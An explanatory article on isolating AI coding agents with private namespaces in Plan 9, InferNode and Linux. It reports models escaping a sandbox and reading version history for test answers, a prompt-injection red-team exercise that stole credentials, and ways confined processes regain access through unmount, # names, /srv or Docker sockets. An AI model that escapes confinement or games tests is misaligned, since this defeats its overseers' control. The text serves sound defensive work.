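# Isolating software agents with private views of files, networks and other resources

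## Why a program can reach everything its user can

A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions for someone. Today it is usually a language model that can run commands and call tools. For example, it might read a bug report, edit files, run the tests and try again. Isolating an agent means running it in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code inside it can read, change or contact. One way to build a sandbox is to give the agent a private view of the computer, in which it can name or reach only chosen files, network destinations and other resources. The problem of isolating programs is older than language models, and much of its vocabulary comes from operating systems research of the 1970s.

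Isolation is needed because an ordinary operating system does little to stop a program from using all the rights of the person who started it. Coding agents run commands "with the same permissions and entitlements as the user", according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (2026), and many people add no further restrictions. In an informal survey reported in *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), fewer than 40% of 68 people who use coding agents ran them in a sandbox. Prasakis recruited the respondents through personal contacts, a startup community and a university course, so the figure is only weak evidence of how common sandboxing is.

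### How a program gets at a file

A process is a running program, and the operating system gives each process its own memory, rights and resources. The kernel, the core of the operating system, operates the disk and the network card for all processes, so a process that needs a file or a connection has to send the kernel a request, known as a system call. A text editor makes one system call to open a file, others to read it and another to close it.

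Suppose one of Alice's programs on a Linux machine has to read a file of notes. The program makes the "open" system call with the file's name and the kind of access it needs, here reading. The kernel finds the file by looking up the name in its namespace, the table that maps names to resources. It then compares the process's user and group numbers with the file's owner, group and nine permission bits. A process normally inherits its numbers from the process that started it, in a chain that goes back to Alice's login. The permission bits specify whether the owner, members of the group and everybody else may read, write or execute the file. If the process has the owner's user number, only the owner's bits apply. The kernel returns either a file descriptor, a small number that the process uses for all further work on the open file, or an error.

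The Linux kernel documentation's *Credentials in Linux* calls this comparison a "security calculation". The calculation uses the numbers on the process, the record on the file and the requested action, but not the identity of the program or the purpose of the request. Unix permissions "do not allow the arbitrary specification of subjects", according to the Linux kernel documentation. A file's permissions can treat Alice and Bob differently, but they apply equally to Alice's text editor and her coding agent. Access control lists, added later, let a file's owner list more users and groups, but not individual programs.

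### Alice's coding agent

Now Alice asks a coding agent to fix a bug in one project folder. Her home directory contains that folder, an SSH key that proves her identity to other computers, and a file of credentials for her company's cloud account. Credentials are secrets, such as keys or tokens, that prove a right to use a service. The agent also needs network access to a package registry, from which it downloads the libraries the project depends on, and to the model service, the remote server that runs the language model.

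| Resource | What the bug fix needs | What a process started by Alice gets |
|---|---|---|
| Project folder | Read and write | Read and write |
| Compilers and system libraries | Read | Read |
| SSH key | Nothing | Read and write |
| Cloud credentials | Nothing | Read and write |
| Rest of the home directory | Nothing | Read and write |
| Package registry | Connect | Connect |
| Model service | Connect | Connect |
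| Rest of the internet | Nothing | Connect |

The rights in the last column are ambient authority, meaning the agent holds them merely because Alice started it, whether or not its task needs them. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) applies the term to "credentials and permissions automatically available in execution environments". MIT's lecture notes *Capabilities and other protection mechanisms* (2014) trace the problem to the word "automatically". A process names a resource, and the kernel applies whatever rights the process has, without requiring it to present a particular one.

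An SSH key normally has permission bits that let only its owner read it. These keep Bob from reading Alice's key, but her agent can still read it because the agent's process carries her user number and therefore counts as the owner. Other programs that Alice runs under her account can normally read the agent's own secrets for the same reason. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, for example, keeps its keys on Linux in a file with owner-only permissions, according to Anthropic's security documentation.

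None of this requires a malicious program. The MIT notes describe an old case in which a Fortran compiler had the right to update a file of usage statistics. Users could choose where the compiler wrote its output, so a user with no right to change the statistics file could overwrite it by giving its name as the output file. The compiler was working for two parties and applied the rights of one to a request from the other. Programmers call such a program a confused deputy. The compiler's developers could have added a check wherever it opens a file, but they would have had to find every such place in code that was correct until the compiler acquired the extra right.

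NVIDIA recommends running the agent under a second user account where possible, as an extra layer of protection, but this is awkward on its own. On most systems, only an administrator can create the account, according to the MIT notes. Alice then has to give the new user access to the project folder, and the agent can still read anything else on the machine that is open to everyone. Traditional Unix permissions also provide "no real answer", according to the notes, for cutting off a single process from the network.

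### Three sources of harm

Ambient authority does little damage as long as every program does only what its user wants. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes three ways an agent can end up doing something its user doesn't want.

A user may cause harm through malice or carelessness, for example by asking the agent to get around an annoying check or to run a destructive command that the user does not understand.

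The model may also misbehave, causing the agent to take a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen its Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. The company expects better models to make fewer plain mistakes but also to be better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid, so improving the models does not by itself reduce this risk.

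The remaining source is an outside attacker, who may attack the software around the model by conventional means or may use prompt injection. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or a code comment, and the agent follows them. This works because the model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one body of text, with nothing that reliably separates them. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, found trusted and untrusted text mixed in this way in all four agents they examined.

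The hidden instruction might be in the description of a library that Alice's agent has just downloaded, and it might tell the agent to send her cloud credentials to a stranger's server. The kernel would allow every step, because the process runs as Alice, the file belongs to her, and she may connect to any server. The agent is then in the same position as the Fortran compiler, since it uses Alice's rights to act on the file and server that the attacker named.

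The three sources can also combine. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, in a controlled exercise, tricked an employee by email into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup work but contained a request to send out the employee's cloud credentials. The researcher ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude completed the theft in 24 of them. This was one prompt in one company's own exercise, so it is weak evidence of how often such tricks succeed in general. The model's defences did not help because they are meant to catch departures from what the user wants, and here the user had typed the request.

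Anthropic concludes that training and filters shape what an agent tends to do, and that only limits on its environment settle what it is able to do. If credentials never enter the sandbox, nobody can steal them from there, whichever of the three sources is at work. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), on the risks of leaving programming largely to AI models, arrives at much the same place. It traces several kinds of attack to one root: agents exercise real authority on the strength of judgements that may be wrong or manipulated. Better detection lowers the risk without removing it. (Asking the user to approve each action is another option, but people soon approve nearly everything.)

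### Refusing a request, or leaving nothing to name

Alice can limit her agent by letting every name keep its usual meaning and having the kernel refuse certain requests. When the agent's process tries to open the SSH key, the kernel finds the file, applies an extra set of rules and returns an error. Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a process give up some of its own rights, works this way. Salaün (2026) writes in *Landlock* that its purpose is to restrict "ambient rights (e.g. global filesystem or network access)". To the agent, a refusal looks like any other failure. In the restricted test environments of *Permission Denied* (2026), a forbidden write fails just as it would on a read-only disk, and a forbidden web request returns the standard code for "forbidden".

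Alice can instead change what the names lead to. The kernel then uses a private namespace to look up the names the agent requests. In that namespace, her home directory holds the project folder and nothing else of hers. A request for the SSH key fails the same way as a request for a file that never existed. Bell Labs built an operating system, Plan 9, around private namespaces.

*Aegis OS* (2026), a system for running coding agents, uses both methods. On macOS, its pattern rules block the SSH directory and the files where common tools such as git keep their tokens. On Linux, it covers each home directory with an empty one, then restores only what the agent needs, mainly compilers and a working copy of the project. If Alice has saved a key under an unusual name, it won't match the macOS patterns, but it will still be hidden on Linux.

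This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of a private view. Much of the difference comes from listing what to allow instead of what to block, and a system that refuses access can do that too. For example, Anthropic's documentation for the Claude Code sandbox describes a configuration that denies reads throughout the home directory except in the project, which also protects Alice's oddly named key.

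Some differences remain. A file can have more than one name, which the MIT notes list among the reasons it is hard to judge a system call by the path it contains. In a private namespace, a symbolic link (a small file that redirects to another name) leads nowhere if its target is missing from the view. A hard link, which is a second full name for the same file, would still work if someone had already put one in the project folder. A private view can also put a harmless substitute under a familiar name. *Aegis OS* gives the agent its own home and temporary-file directories, so programs that expect these directories keep running, whereas a refusal would have stopped them with an error.

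An agent can understand a refusal more easily than a missing resource. When the Claude Code sandbox blocks a connection, the result includes the host's name, and Alice can decide whether to allow the connection. A file missing from a private view looks the same as a file that nobody created, so an agent may waste time searching for it.

A private view also doesn't protect anything that remains in it. On Linux, *Aegis OS* leaves the rest of the file system visible and read-only, including the sockets (local connection points) of other agents on the machine. It therefore had to add a random token for each sandbox so that one agent could not impersonate another.

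### Two tests for any design

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out principles for designing protection, two of which serve as tests here. Least privilege requires every program to run with only the rights its job needs. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object.

For Alice's agent, least privilege is the middle column of the table. That column is hard to write down because it depends on the task. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* gives the example of an agent asked to fix a failing test, which should not give it the right to change the pipeline, the automated machinery that builds and releases the software. But a bug may be in a library Alice had not thought of, on a server she had not listed. If the agent's view is too narrow, it cannot do the work, and each hasty addition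 gives an attacker more to use.

Complete mediation requires every access to be checked, so it matters where the check takes place. An agent program can inspect each command before running it, but coding agents also write and execute scripts. NVIDIA points out that once a script runs as a separate process, the agent program can't monitor or control what it does. The kernel receives the system calls of every process, however it started. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they examined enforced file access at the same privilege level as the code that handles incoming text, so no protected boundary separated the check from the part most exposed to an attacker.

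A design can do well on one test and badly on the other. The Claude Code sandbox is off by default. Once Alice turns it on, the operating system applies its limits to the agent's sandboxed shell commands and every process they start, so mediation is good for those commands and processes. But according to Anthropic, the default settings let those commands read nearly the whole computer, including credential files, and the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside the sandbox under separate rules. Alice's SSH key stays readable until she adds a rule for it.

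It is also difficult to prove that a system passes the tests. Saltzer and Schroeder called preventing all unauthorized use "a negative kind of requirement". To prove that a system meets it, one would have to show that its designers had anticipated every possible threat.

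## How Plan 9 gives each process its own view of the system

Bell Labs researchers started work on Plan 9 in the late 1980s. They wanted to combine many small computers into one system, so that a person could sit down at any terminal and find their own working environment there. Containing hostile programs was not their main concern. *The Use of Name Spaces in Plan 9*, by Pike, Presotto and colleagues, bases the design on two ideas. Every resource, local or remote, appears as a tree of files, and each process builds its own namespace from these trees. Isolation is almost a by-product of this design, because a process has trouble using a resource it cannot name.

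### Connections and processes as files

Many files in a Plan 9 tree are not stored on disk. The kernel generates their contents when a program reads them, and treats what a program writes to them as a command. For example, reading `/dev/time` returns the current time as a number of seconds.

The directory `/proc` has a subdirectory for each running process. In it, the file `mem` gives access to the process's memory, `status` describes its owner and state, and `ctl` accepts commands. A program can end process 27 by writing "kill" to `/proc/27/ctl`. Network connections work in much the same way. Pike, Presotto and colleagues (1995), in *Plan 9 from Bell Labs*, explain how a program connects to a server over TCP, the protocol behind most internet traffic:

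1. The program opens `/net/tcp/clone`, which reserves an unused connection.
2. It reads the connection's number from that file, say 4.
3. It writes "connect" and the server's address to `/net/tcp/4/ctl`.
4. It exchanges data with the server by reading and writing `/net/tcp/4/data`.

If Alice leaves `/net` out of her coding agent's namespace, the agent has no file it can use to make a network connection. If she leaves out `/proc`, it has no file it can use to read the memory of her other programs or stop them. She doesn't need a separate mechanism for each kind of resource.

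Leaving a directory out of a process's view does not prevent it from creating processes or sharing memory, because Plan 9 provides these through ordinary system calls. A more serious limit for Alice is that internet addresses are not names in the tree. Pike and colleagues decided against making them so because different networks have addressing rules that do not fit one hierarchy. Instead, a program writes the address as text into a control file. An agent that has `/net` can therefore connect to a stranger's server as easily as to the package registry.

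Alice could get around this by giving the agent a substitute `/net`, served by a program that checks every "connect" command before passing it on. Plan 9 allows this because an ordinary process can serve a file tree. The window system is one such process, and the `iostats` command places another between a process and the outside world to record that process's use of files.

### What happens when a program opens a file

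A program that serves a file tree communicates with its clients through a protocol called 9P, which has 17 types of message. Suppose one of Alice's programs opens a file on a file server elsewhere on the network. Her machine has already connected to the server, and the two have proved their identities to each other. An "attach" message has then given her machine a fid, a number that stands for a place in the server's tree, here the root. The attach message includes Alice's user name, and every fid that derives from this one has her permissions. To open the file, the kernel on her machine sends these messages:

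1. "Clone" copies the fid, so that the original still points to the root.
2. "Walk" moves the copy down one level in the tree. The kernel sends one walk for each part of the path.
3. "Open" makes the server check Alice's permissions for the file and prepare it for use.
4. "Read" and "write" transfer data at any position in the file.
5. "Clunk" tells the server that the program has finished with the fid.

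The server has no record of the client's namespace. Alice's kernel keeps it in a mount table, which is a list of pairs of places. After every successful walk, the kernel checks whether the place it has reached is the first in a pair. If so, it continues from the second, which may be on a different server. Two processes can therefore use the same path and reach different files. The kernel identifies a place by its server and a unique file number rather than by its path, which avoids some of the trouble that several names for one file cause in other systems.

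Kernel drivers, such as those for processes and networks, provide the 9P file operations as ordinary procedure calls. The kernel translates these calls into 9P messages only when the files are outside the kernel. A program does not need to know which kind of file it has opened.

The private view supplements the older permission checks. A process can open a file only if a path in its namespace leads to the file and the server's checks allow the user to open it.

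### Building a namespace

A process changes its namespace with three system calls. `mount` takes an open connection to a file server and attaches the server's tree at a chosen directory. `bind` makes part of the existing namespace visible at a second place, and `unmount` removes an earlier attachment. A process can use these calls on its own namespace without an administrator's help (Plan 9 has no all-powerful administrator account).

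Bell Labs kept a daily backup of its files and made it available as a file tree. A programmer who suspects that a recent change to a library caused a bug can use `bind` to place the old version from the backup over the current one, then compile again. Plan 9 gives each window its own namespace, so the substitution affects only programs in that window and disappears when the programmer closes the window.

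Instead of replacing the old directory, the new one can go before or after it, which creates a union directory. When a program looks for a file in a union, the kernel searches the member directories in order and takes the first match. For example, `/bin` is a union of directories that hold the programs for the machine's processor, a collection of shell scripts and often the user's own programs. New files go into the first member that has permission to receive them. Alice could thus add a scratch directory for the agent to a union of shared directories and have all new files go there. Only the ordinary file permissions would protect existing files in the shared directories.

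How far a change to the namespace reaches depends on `rfork`, the system call that creates a process. Its argument is a set of flags that determine what the new process shares with its parent. The Plan 9 manual gives three choices for the namespace:

| Flag | Namespace of the new process |
|---|---|
| None | Shared with the parent, so a change by either affects both |
| `RFNAMEG` | A copy of the parent's, after which changes are separate |
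| `RFCNAMEG` | Clean, so the process has to build a new one |

A shared namespace is unsuitable for confining an agent, because anything Alice removes from the agent's view also disappears from her own. With a copy, the agent starts with everything she has, and she must think of everything to remove. A clean namespace is in effect an allowlist, because the agent can reach only what she adds to it.

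Bell Labs used private namespaces for security in at least one place, its servers for anonymous file transfer. Guests ran in a restricted namespace that left out the system's programs, and they could reach only the local files that somebody had bound into it. Pike and colleagues called the result "a kind of cage around untrusted users".

### How a process can get back what its view leaves out

Restricting a namespace does not fully isolate a process, because the kernel also accepts special names that work whatever the namespace contains. These names start with `#` and a letter, such as `#p` for the process driver and `#I` for the internet driver. They exist because a process needs some way to refer to a driver before it can bind it to a path such as `/net`. Moody points out in *Namespaces as Security Domains* that a process in a carefully reduced namespace can use these names to reattach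 what its creator left out, so leaving out `/net` removes only the usual path to the network.

The most important driver here is `#s`, which provides `/srv`, a directory where file servers post connections for other processes to mount. One of these connections leads to the machine's real root file system. An agent running under Alice's name that can reach `/srv` can mount that file system and read her SSH key.

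A process may also be able to undo what its creator did. When one directory covers another, the original is still underneath, and `unmount` brings it back. Jeandel (2024), in *Namespaces (part 1)*, tried this on 9front, a version of Plan 9 still under development. Covering a home directory hid its files only until the user removed the cover, and a substitute `/net` could be removed in the same way. Jeandel suggests a separate root directory that does not include the `unmount` command. That would stop somebody who can only run the commands provided, but a coding agent can write a program that makes the `unmount` system call directly.

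### RFNOMNT and its replacements

Another flag to `rfork`, `RFNOMNT`, stops a process from using the `#` names and from mounting anything more. Whatever is already in the namespace continues to work. The version described in the 9front manual exempts a few drivers, including those for pipes, environment variables and the console.

Moody found RFNOMNT effective but "too large a hammer in practice". A process that uses it can no longer mount or bind anything, not even to rearrange files it already has. Programs often start other programs, which start others in turn, and any of them may need to adjust its namespace. Only one program in such a chain can use RFNOMNT, and this works only if none of the later ones needs `mount` or `bind`. If a launcher sets the flag before starting Alice's agent, for example, the agent can't bind a different version of a library in the usual place to run a test.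 The launcher can't leave it to the agent to set the flag either, since the agent is what Alice wants to confine.

Moody preferred the gradual approach of OpenBSD, a Unix system in which a program can give up access to parts of the file system and groups of system calls one after another. Linux also allows a gradual approach, through namespaces that give a process private versions of particular global resources. Atkins (2003) had raised a similar possibility for Plan 9 in an online discussion, suggesting a control file that would let a process remove individual drivers from its own view and that of its descendants.

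9front now has the `chdev` command for this. A process writes a list of driver letters to `/dev/drivers` to keep only those drivers or to keep all except those, and it can also give up every driver. The kernel stores one bit per driver with the namespace and checks it whenever a process uses a name that begins with `#`. In the code that Moody prints, a write to `/dev/drivers` can only forbid more drivers, so a process cannot use a later write to recover a driver it gave up. Mounting has its own driver, and a process that gives it up can no longer mount or bind. `chdev` can therefore impose all of RFNOMNT's restrictions or only some of them.

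As with RFNOMNT, anything already bound in the namespace stays, so a process can keep part of what a driver offers and lose the rest. For example, it can bind one of the machine's network stacks (a complete set of network interfaces and protocols) to `/net` and then give up the internet driver so that it can't attach any other stack. The `ns` file in the process's `/proc` directory lists its attachments and the drivers it may still use, so Alice could check what an agent can reach without reading the program that set it up.

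Removing access to the bulletin board, `/srv`, would break many programs that need it for legitimate purposes. Instead, a process can open the file `/srv/clone` to create a new, empty board, and bind it over `/srv` for itself and its descendants before giving up access to the driver for the global board. These processes can then post services for one another without seeing those on the rest of the machine. A private board can have private boards of its own, and it closes when no process has its `clone` file open any longer.

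### A web server with only its own pages

Moody's main example is a web server that should see the files in `/lib/www` and nothing else on the disk. First, somebody runs the command `srvfs`, which offers that directory as a file tree of its own and posts it on the bulletin board as `www`. The server itself normally switches on startup to `none`, a user with very few rights, and Plan 9 makes a process build a new namespace from scratch when it changes users. It does so by following a namespace file, a short list of commands. Apart from comments, Moody's has four lines:

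1. `bind #s /srv` attaches the bulletin board at its usual place, so the server can find the posted services.
2. `mount /srv/www /lib/` connects to the `www` service and attaches its files at `/lib`.
3. `unmount /srv` takes the board out of the namespace again. The web pages stay, because the connection to them is already open.
4. `chdev -r s` gives up the driver behind the board.

Without the last line, an attacker who took over the server could repeat the first line and then mount the real root file system. Removing the pages from `/lib` would gain the attacker nothing, because the namespace started out empty and so there is nothing of value underneath.

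The file is only a sketch, though. It doesn't attach a network, which a web server almost certainly needs. It also drops only one driver, so the server could still attach others, such as the process driver, and file permissions would have to protect other users' processes from it. The other form of `chdev`, which lists the drivers to keep, would better follow the principle of least privilege.

Alice's agent needs files from several places: the project folder, the compilers and the system libraries. Moody describes a program called `protofs` that helps with this by creating a tree of empty directories from a written outline. Alice would bind the real directories onto the empty ones, use `srvfs` to offer the result as a service, and have the agent mount that service as its root. Moody's example uses programs, web pages and a library directory for git, and a listing of the new root shows only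 `bin` and `lib`.

Moody warns that if the new tree were bound directly over the old root, the process could escape with `unmount`. Offering the tree as a service avoids this, because the agent's `unmount` affects only the agent's own mount table, while the bindings that make up the tree belong to the program serving it. To the agent, the tree is just a file server with a small number of files.

Private views do not yet cover processes. Moody had not yet tried using the `/srv/clone` approach to make private versions of `/proc`, and Jeandel found no way to give two terminals separate lists of processes. Alice can leave out `/proc` and the process driver, but then the agent can't use a debugger or stop a test that hangs. If she includes them, the agent can see every process on the machine and interfere with her other programs.

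### InferNode, an agent in a namespace

*Quine* (2026) runs language-model agents as ordinary Unix processes, but says the wider question of what an operating system should expose to them is closer to the Plan 9 tradition. InferNode applies that tradition directly, as a fork of Inferno, a later Bell Labs system that also uses 9P and private namespaces. Version 0.1 appeared in April 2026, according to OpenSSF's *infernode*, the project's self-assessment for the Open Source Security Foundation.

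In an example from *Veltro*, which describes InferNode's agent of the same name, the user mounts a language model at `/n/llm`, starts a server with tools for reading, listing, finding and searching files, and gives the agent a folder of documents to summarize. The agent writes its prompt to one file and reads the reply from another, so it can use the model without general network access. An ordinary `/net` does not separate these two kinds of access.

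To restrict the namespace, InferNode makes a "shadow" directory that contains only the permitted items and binds it over the original. It does this for the directories that hold programs, devices, mounted services, libraries and temporary files, and finally for the root. A further step checks that dangerous paths are gone and necessary ones still work. When Veltro starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent inherits the restricted namespace, and the parent can pass on a subset of what it has. An agent that can search and read documents might start one that can only read them. According to InferNode, a sub-agent can narrow its view further but never widen it. (Giving a sub-agent less authority than its parent is a problem with a long history outside Plan 9 too.)

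The project's home page, InferNode's *From the lineage of Unix and Plan 9 comes the future*, calls the isolation "mathematically proven", and InferNode's *Security* reports "zero violations" from three verification tools. One tool checks an abstract model of namespaces, another looks for errors when several processes act at once, and the third examines the kernel's C code. This work uncovered three race conditions (errors that depend on the timing of events), which the developers have since addressed. The project reports that the tools checked between a few thousand and over three billion states, but checking more states does not broaden the statement that was proved.

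That statement is narrower than the slogans. The central theorem is that a resource mounted after a namespace is copied cannot appear in the child "unless the child explicitly mounts it", so what Alice later mounts for herself won't leak into her agent's view. But Moody is concerned about a process that mounts things for itself, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

Whether a Veltro agent could do so depends partly on the `#` names. InferNode blocks most of them with `NODEVS`, an Inferno setting that resembles RFNOMNT but applies only to drivers. The Inferno manual lists four exceptions, for pipes, environment variables, posted services and encrypted connections, and describes them as private or separately controllable, so this route looks mostly closed.

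`unmount` is more worrying. Moody warns against binding a shadow directory over the original, and Jeandel undid such a binding on 9front. Inferno's list of namespace operations has `unmount` and the driver restriction, NODEVS, as separate commands, so NODEVS gives no reason to think that the shadow directories are permanent. There is no statement from InferNode that it blocks `unmount` for its agents. An agent with four tools for reading and searching probably can't call it, but NERVsystems' *InferNode*, an overview of the software, counts 39 tool modules, and a coding agent would need to run programs it has written. The claim that an agent can never widen its view is unproven for an agent like that and for its sub-agents. Moody's remedy of serving the reduced tree from another process should work here too.

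InferNode also cites a 2025 paper by P. D. Finn, who maintains the project's self-assessment. The paper reports tests of the underlying design with three language models, using 31 custom attacks and 629 from AgentDojo, a collection of prompt-injection tests. None of the "cross-tool" attacks succeeded. The result is encouraging for defending against attacks that try to make an agent use a tool it doesn't have. It doesn't show whether the design stops an injected instruction that misuses a tool the agent does have, or a program that attacks the namespace itself.

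InferNode's promise that "If you didn't grant it, it doesn't exist" also has a limit when InferNode runs as a program on Linux, macOS or Windows. The host system treats it as an ordinary process with all of Alice's rights. Her SSH key is absent from the agent's namespace, but the program that maintains the namespace can still read it, so an error in that program could expose the key. NERVsystems' *Security Policy* invites reports of flaws in the virtual machine that runs the agent's code, its compiler, the emulated kernel, the 9P code and the namespace code. Alice would have to trust all of these unless the host system also confines InferNode.

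## Private views of files and processes on Linux and macOS

Linux can confine the program that maintains InferNode's namespaces, or a coding agent that Alice runs directly. Its private views are less uniform than Plan 9's because developers added them one kind of resource at a time. A launcher, the program that sets up a sandbox and starts the agent in it, therefore has to combine several mechanisms.

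### From chroot to bind mounts

The oldest of these is `chroot`, a Unix system call that changes a process's root directory, where the kernel starts looking up any path that begins with `/`. If Alice makes `/sandbox` the agent's root, a request for `/home/alice/.ssh` leads to `/sandbox/home/alice/.ssh`, which doesn't exist. The agent's child processes inherit the new root.

According to Linux man-pages' *chroot(2)*, the call is "not intended to be used for any kind of security purpose". It changes only one step in looking up paths. The process keeps its open files and current directory, which may be outside the new root directory. If somebody moves a process's current directory out of the new root directory, the process moves out too. A process with administrator privileges can get out on its own. `chroot` affects only files, so the agent can still see Alice's other processes and use her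 network.

Mount namespaces are a better foundation. A mount attaches a tree of files, such as the contents of a disk, at a directory. The kernel keeps a list of mounts, and a mount namespace gives a group of processes its own list. According to *mount_namespaces(7)* in the Linux man-pages, the new list starts as a copy of the parent's, much as with Plan 9's `RFNAMEG` flag. By default, later changes to one list don't affect the other.

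This separation was sometimes too strict early on, because anyone who inserted an optical disk had to mount it again in every namespace. Linux 2.6.15 therefore let mounts in different namespaces share later changes, in one direction or both. If Alice attaches a backup drive under a shared mount, the drive will also appear in her agent's view. The standard `unshare` command prevents this by marking every mount in a new namespace as private.

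A bind mount makes an existing directory visible at a second path, as `bind` does on Plan 9. Both paths lead to the same files, so an edit made through one appears at the other, but the launcher can make the second path read-only. To limit what the agent can see, the launcher creates a mount namespace, binds only what the agent needs into a new, empty tree, makes that tree the root and then detaches the old root. This leaves no original directories underneath the new tree, which avoids the problem Jeandel found on 9front, where a user could remove a cover and find the original directory.

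### Processes and users

musemamba's *Linux Namespaces*, a programmer's blog post, lists eight types of namespace and the version of Linux in which each appeared:

| Namespace | What it makes private | Linux version |
|---|---|---|
| Mount | List of mounts | 2.4.19 |
| UTS | Name of the computer | 2.6.19 |
| IPC | Shared memory, semaphores and message queues | 2.6.19 |
| PID | Process numbers | 2.6.24 |
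| Network | Network devices, addresses, ports and firewall rules | 2.6.29 |
| User | User and group numbers, administrator privileges | 3.8 |
| Cgroup | View of the groups that Linux uses to ration resources | 4.6 |
| Time | Offsets of two system clocks | 5.6 |

PID namespaces provide a private view of processes, which Moody and Jeandel lacked on 9front. With a PID namespace and a matching `/proc`, Alice's agent can stop a hanging test without being able to see or stop her other programs. Alice can still see the agent's processes from outside, where they have different process IDs. When the first process in the namespace ends, the kernel kills all the others, so no background job keeps running after the sandbox ends.

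IPC namespaces also limit how programs can exchange data. Two processes can normally share memory by using the same key, but in different IPC namespaces the same key refers to different memory.

User namespaces let Alice set all this up without an administrator. A user namespace maps the user numbers inside it to other numbers outside, so a process can be user 0, the administrator, on the inside while the rest of the machine treats it as Alice. It is the only type of namespace that an ordinary process can create without special privileges. The process then has administrator privileges inside it and can use them to create the other types. Despite the mapping, the agent still has the owner's rights over any of Alice's files in its view, including her SSH key if it is there.

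User namespaces also let ordinary programs reach kernel code that was once reserved for administrators, so some distributions restrict these namespaces. Anthropic tells Claude Code users on Ubuntu 24.04 and later to install a security profile so that the sandbox can create its namespaces.

### What bubblewrap builds for Alice's agent

Bubblewrap is a small command-line tool that assembles these pieces. Flatpak, a system for distributing Linux applications, uses it, and so does Claude Code on Linux. It always creates a mount namespace with an empty root directory held in memory, and its options then add to that root in the order given. Alice might start her agent's commands like this:

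```
bwrap --unshare-user --unshare-ipc --unshare-pid \
      --ro-bind /usr /usr \
      --symlink usr/bin /bin \
      --symlink usr/lib /lib \
      --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
      --proc /proc --dev /dev --tmpfs /tmp \
      --bind /home/alice/project /home/alice/project \
      --chdir /home/alice/project \
      --new-session bash
```

The options on the first line create the user, IPC and PID namespaces. The next four give read-only access to the compilers and system libraries, with links where programs look for them. The sandbox then gets its own `/proc`, a small set of devices and an empty directory for temporary files. The project folder appears at its usual path, and the agent can write to it. `--new-session` disconnects the sandbox from Alice's terminal. An earlier flaw let a sandboxed program send input to the terminal as if Alice had typed it, which could run commands outside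 the sandbox.

If the agent now lists `/home/alice`, it sees one entry, `project`. According to Arch Linux's manual page *bwrap*, the tool automatically creates any missing parent directories, so this `/home/alice` is a new directory with the same name as the original. A request for the SSH key fails because the file doesn't exist there. The agent may be able to save a file next to `project`, but the file will be held in memory and disappear when the last process in the sandbox exits.

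The command is a simplified example. Many programs also need some files from `/etc`, such as the certificates for encrypted connections. The agent keeps Alice's network access because the command doesn't create a separate network namespace. It also inherits her environment variables, which are named settings that a process passes to the programs it starts. These sometimes contain credentials. Adding `--clearenv` removes nearly all of the variables.

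Bubblewrap has no security policy of its own, so its protection is "entirely determined by the arguments" passed to it. Adding one path can defeat the other restrictions. For example, if Alice binds in the socket for D-Bus, a message system that Linux programs use, the agent may be able to ask a service outside the sandbox to run commands for it. Anthropic warns that the socket of Docker, a program for running containers, would also give the agent access to the host. Nothing in a directory listing shows that these sockets are more important than other files.

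Claude Code's defaults leave Alice's credential files readable even under bubblewrap, which shows how much the arguments passed to bubblewrap matter. musemamba describes SSH and cloud credentials as hidden by default, but this doesn't match Anthropic's documentation, which is the better authority. If bubblewrap is missing or cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without a sandbox. An organization that depends on the sandbox can configure Claude Code to treat this as an error instead.

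### Rules over the shared tree

Landlock leaves Alice's file tree as it is and checks requests against a list of rules. A launcher specifies the kinds of access to deny, such as reading, writing and deleting files. It then adds exceptions for particular directories and applies the rules to itself before it starts the agent. The agent and every program it starts inherit the restrictions. They can add more, up to 16 layers in all, but cannot remove any. A request has to satisfy every layer as well as the ordinary file permissions.

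Each exception refers to the directory itself, so it still applies if a bind mount makes that directory available at another path. A process under Landlock's file rules also cannot mount or unmount anything, much like a Plan 9 process that has used `RFNOMNT`. Landlock needs neither an administrator nor a user namespace.

Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, trained a language model to work at the command line and ran its commands in a sandbox based on Landlock. They give the sandbox's guarantee as four conditions:

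$$\mathrm{writes}(P) \subseteq W \qquad \mathrm{reads}(P) \subseteq W \cup \mathcal{P}_{ro}$$

$$\mathrm{net}(P) = \varnothing \qquad \mathrm{wall}(P) \leq T_{wall}$$

$P$ is the command's process and all its descendants, so a script cannot get around the conditions by starting another program. $W$ is the task's working directory, and $\mathcal{P}_{ro}$ is a fixed set of system paths that the command may read and execute but not change. The top line means that $P$ writes only inside $W$ and reads only inside $W$ or the system paths. The bottom line means that $P$ has no outside network connections and runs for at most $T_{wall}$, which was 10 seconds in the experiments.

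For Alice's agent, $W$ would be the project folder and $\mathcal{P}_{ro}$ the directories that hold compilers and system libraries. Her SSH key is in neither, so the agent can't read it. Landlock enforces only the conditions on reading and writing. A network namespace cuts off the network, and a separate process enforces the time limit. The conditions don't prevent damage inside $W$, so Su and Wen also reject commands that match known patterns of mass deletion. This check can catch only obvious cases, because a program can delete files in many ways.

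The rules behind the conditions also may not fully enforce them. Su and Wen list the rights to write, create and remove files, but not the right to truncate them (cut them short or empty them). Landlock treats truncation as a separate right and does not deny a right that the rules leave out, so Salaün strongly recommends handling truncation together with writing. If the code follows the published list, a command could empty one of Alice's files outside $W$.

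"Reads" and "writes" also need a narrow definition, because Landlock cannot yet restrict several operations on a file's metadata, the information that the system stores about the file. The agent may be able to learn the size and dates of a file it can't open. It could also change the permission bits on Alice's SSH key, because it runs as the key's owner.

The restrictions Landlock can apply also depend on the kernel. Version 3 of its interface added control over truncating files, version 4 added TCP ports, version 6 added signals to other processes, and version 10 added UDP, another internet protocol. Salaün advises programs to check the version and apply whatever restrictions it supports. This is sensible for software that has to run everywhere, but the same launcher may protect Alice less on an older computer without her noticing.

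### macOS and OpenBSD

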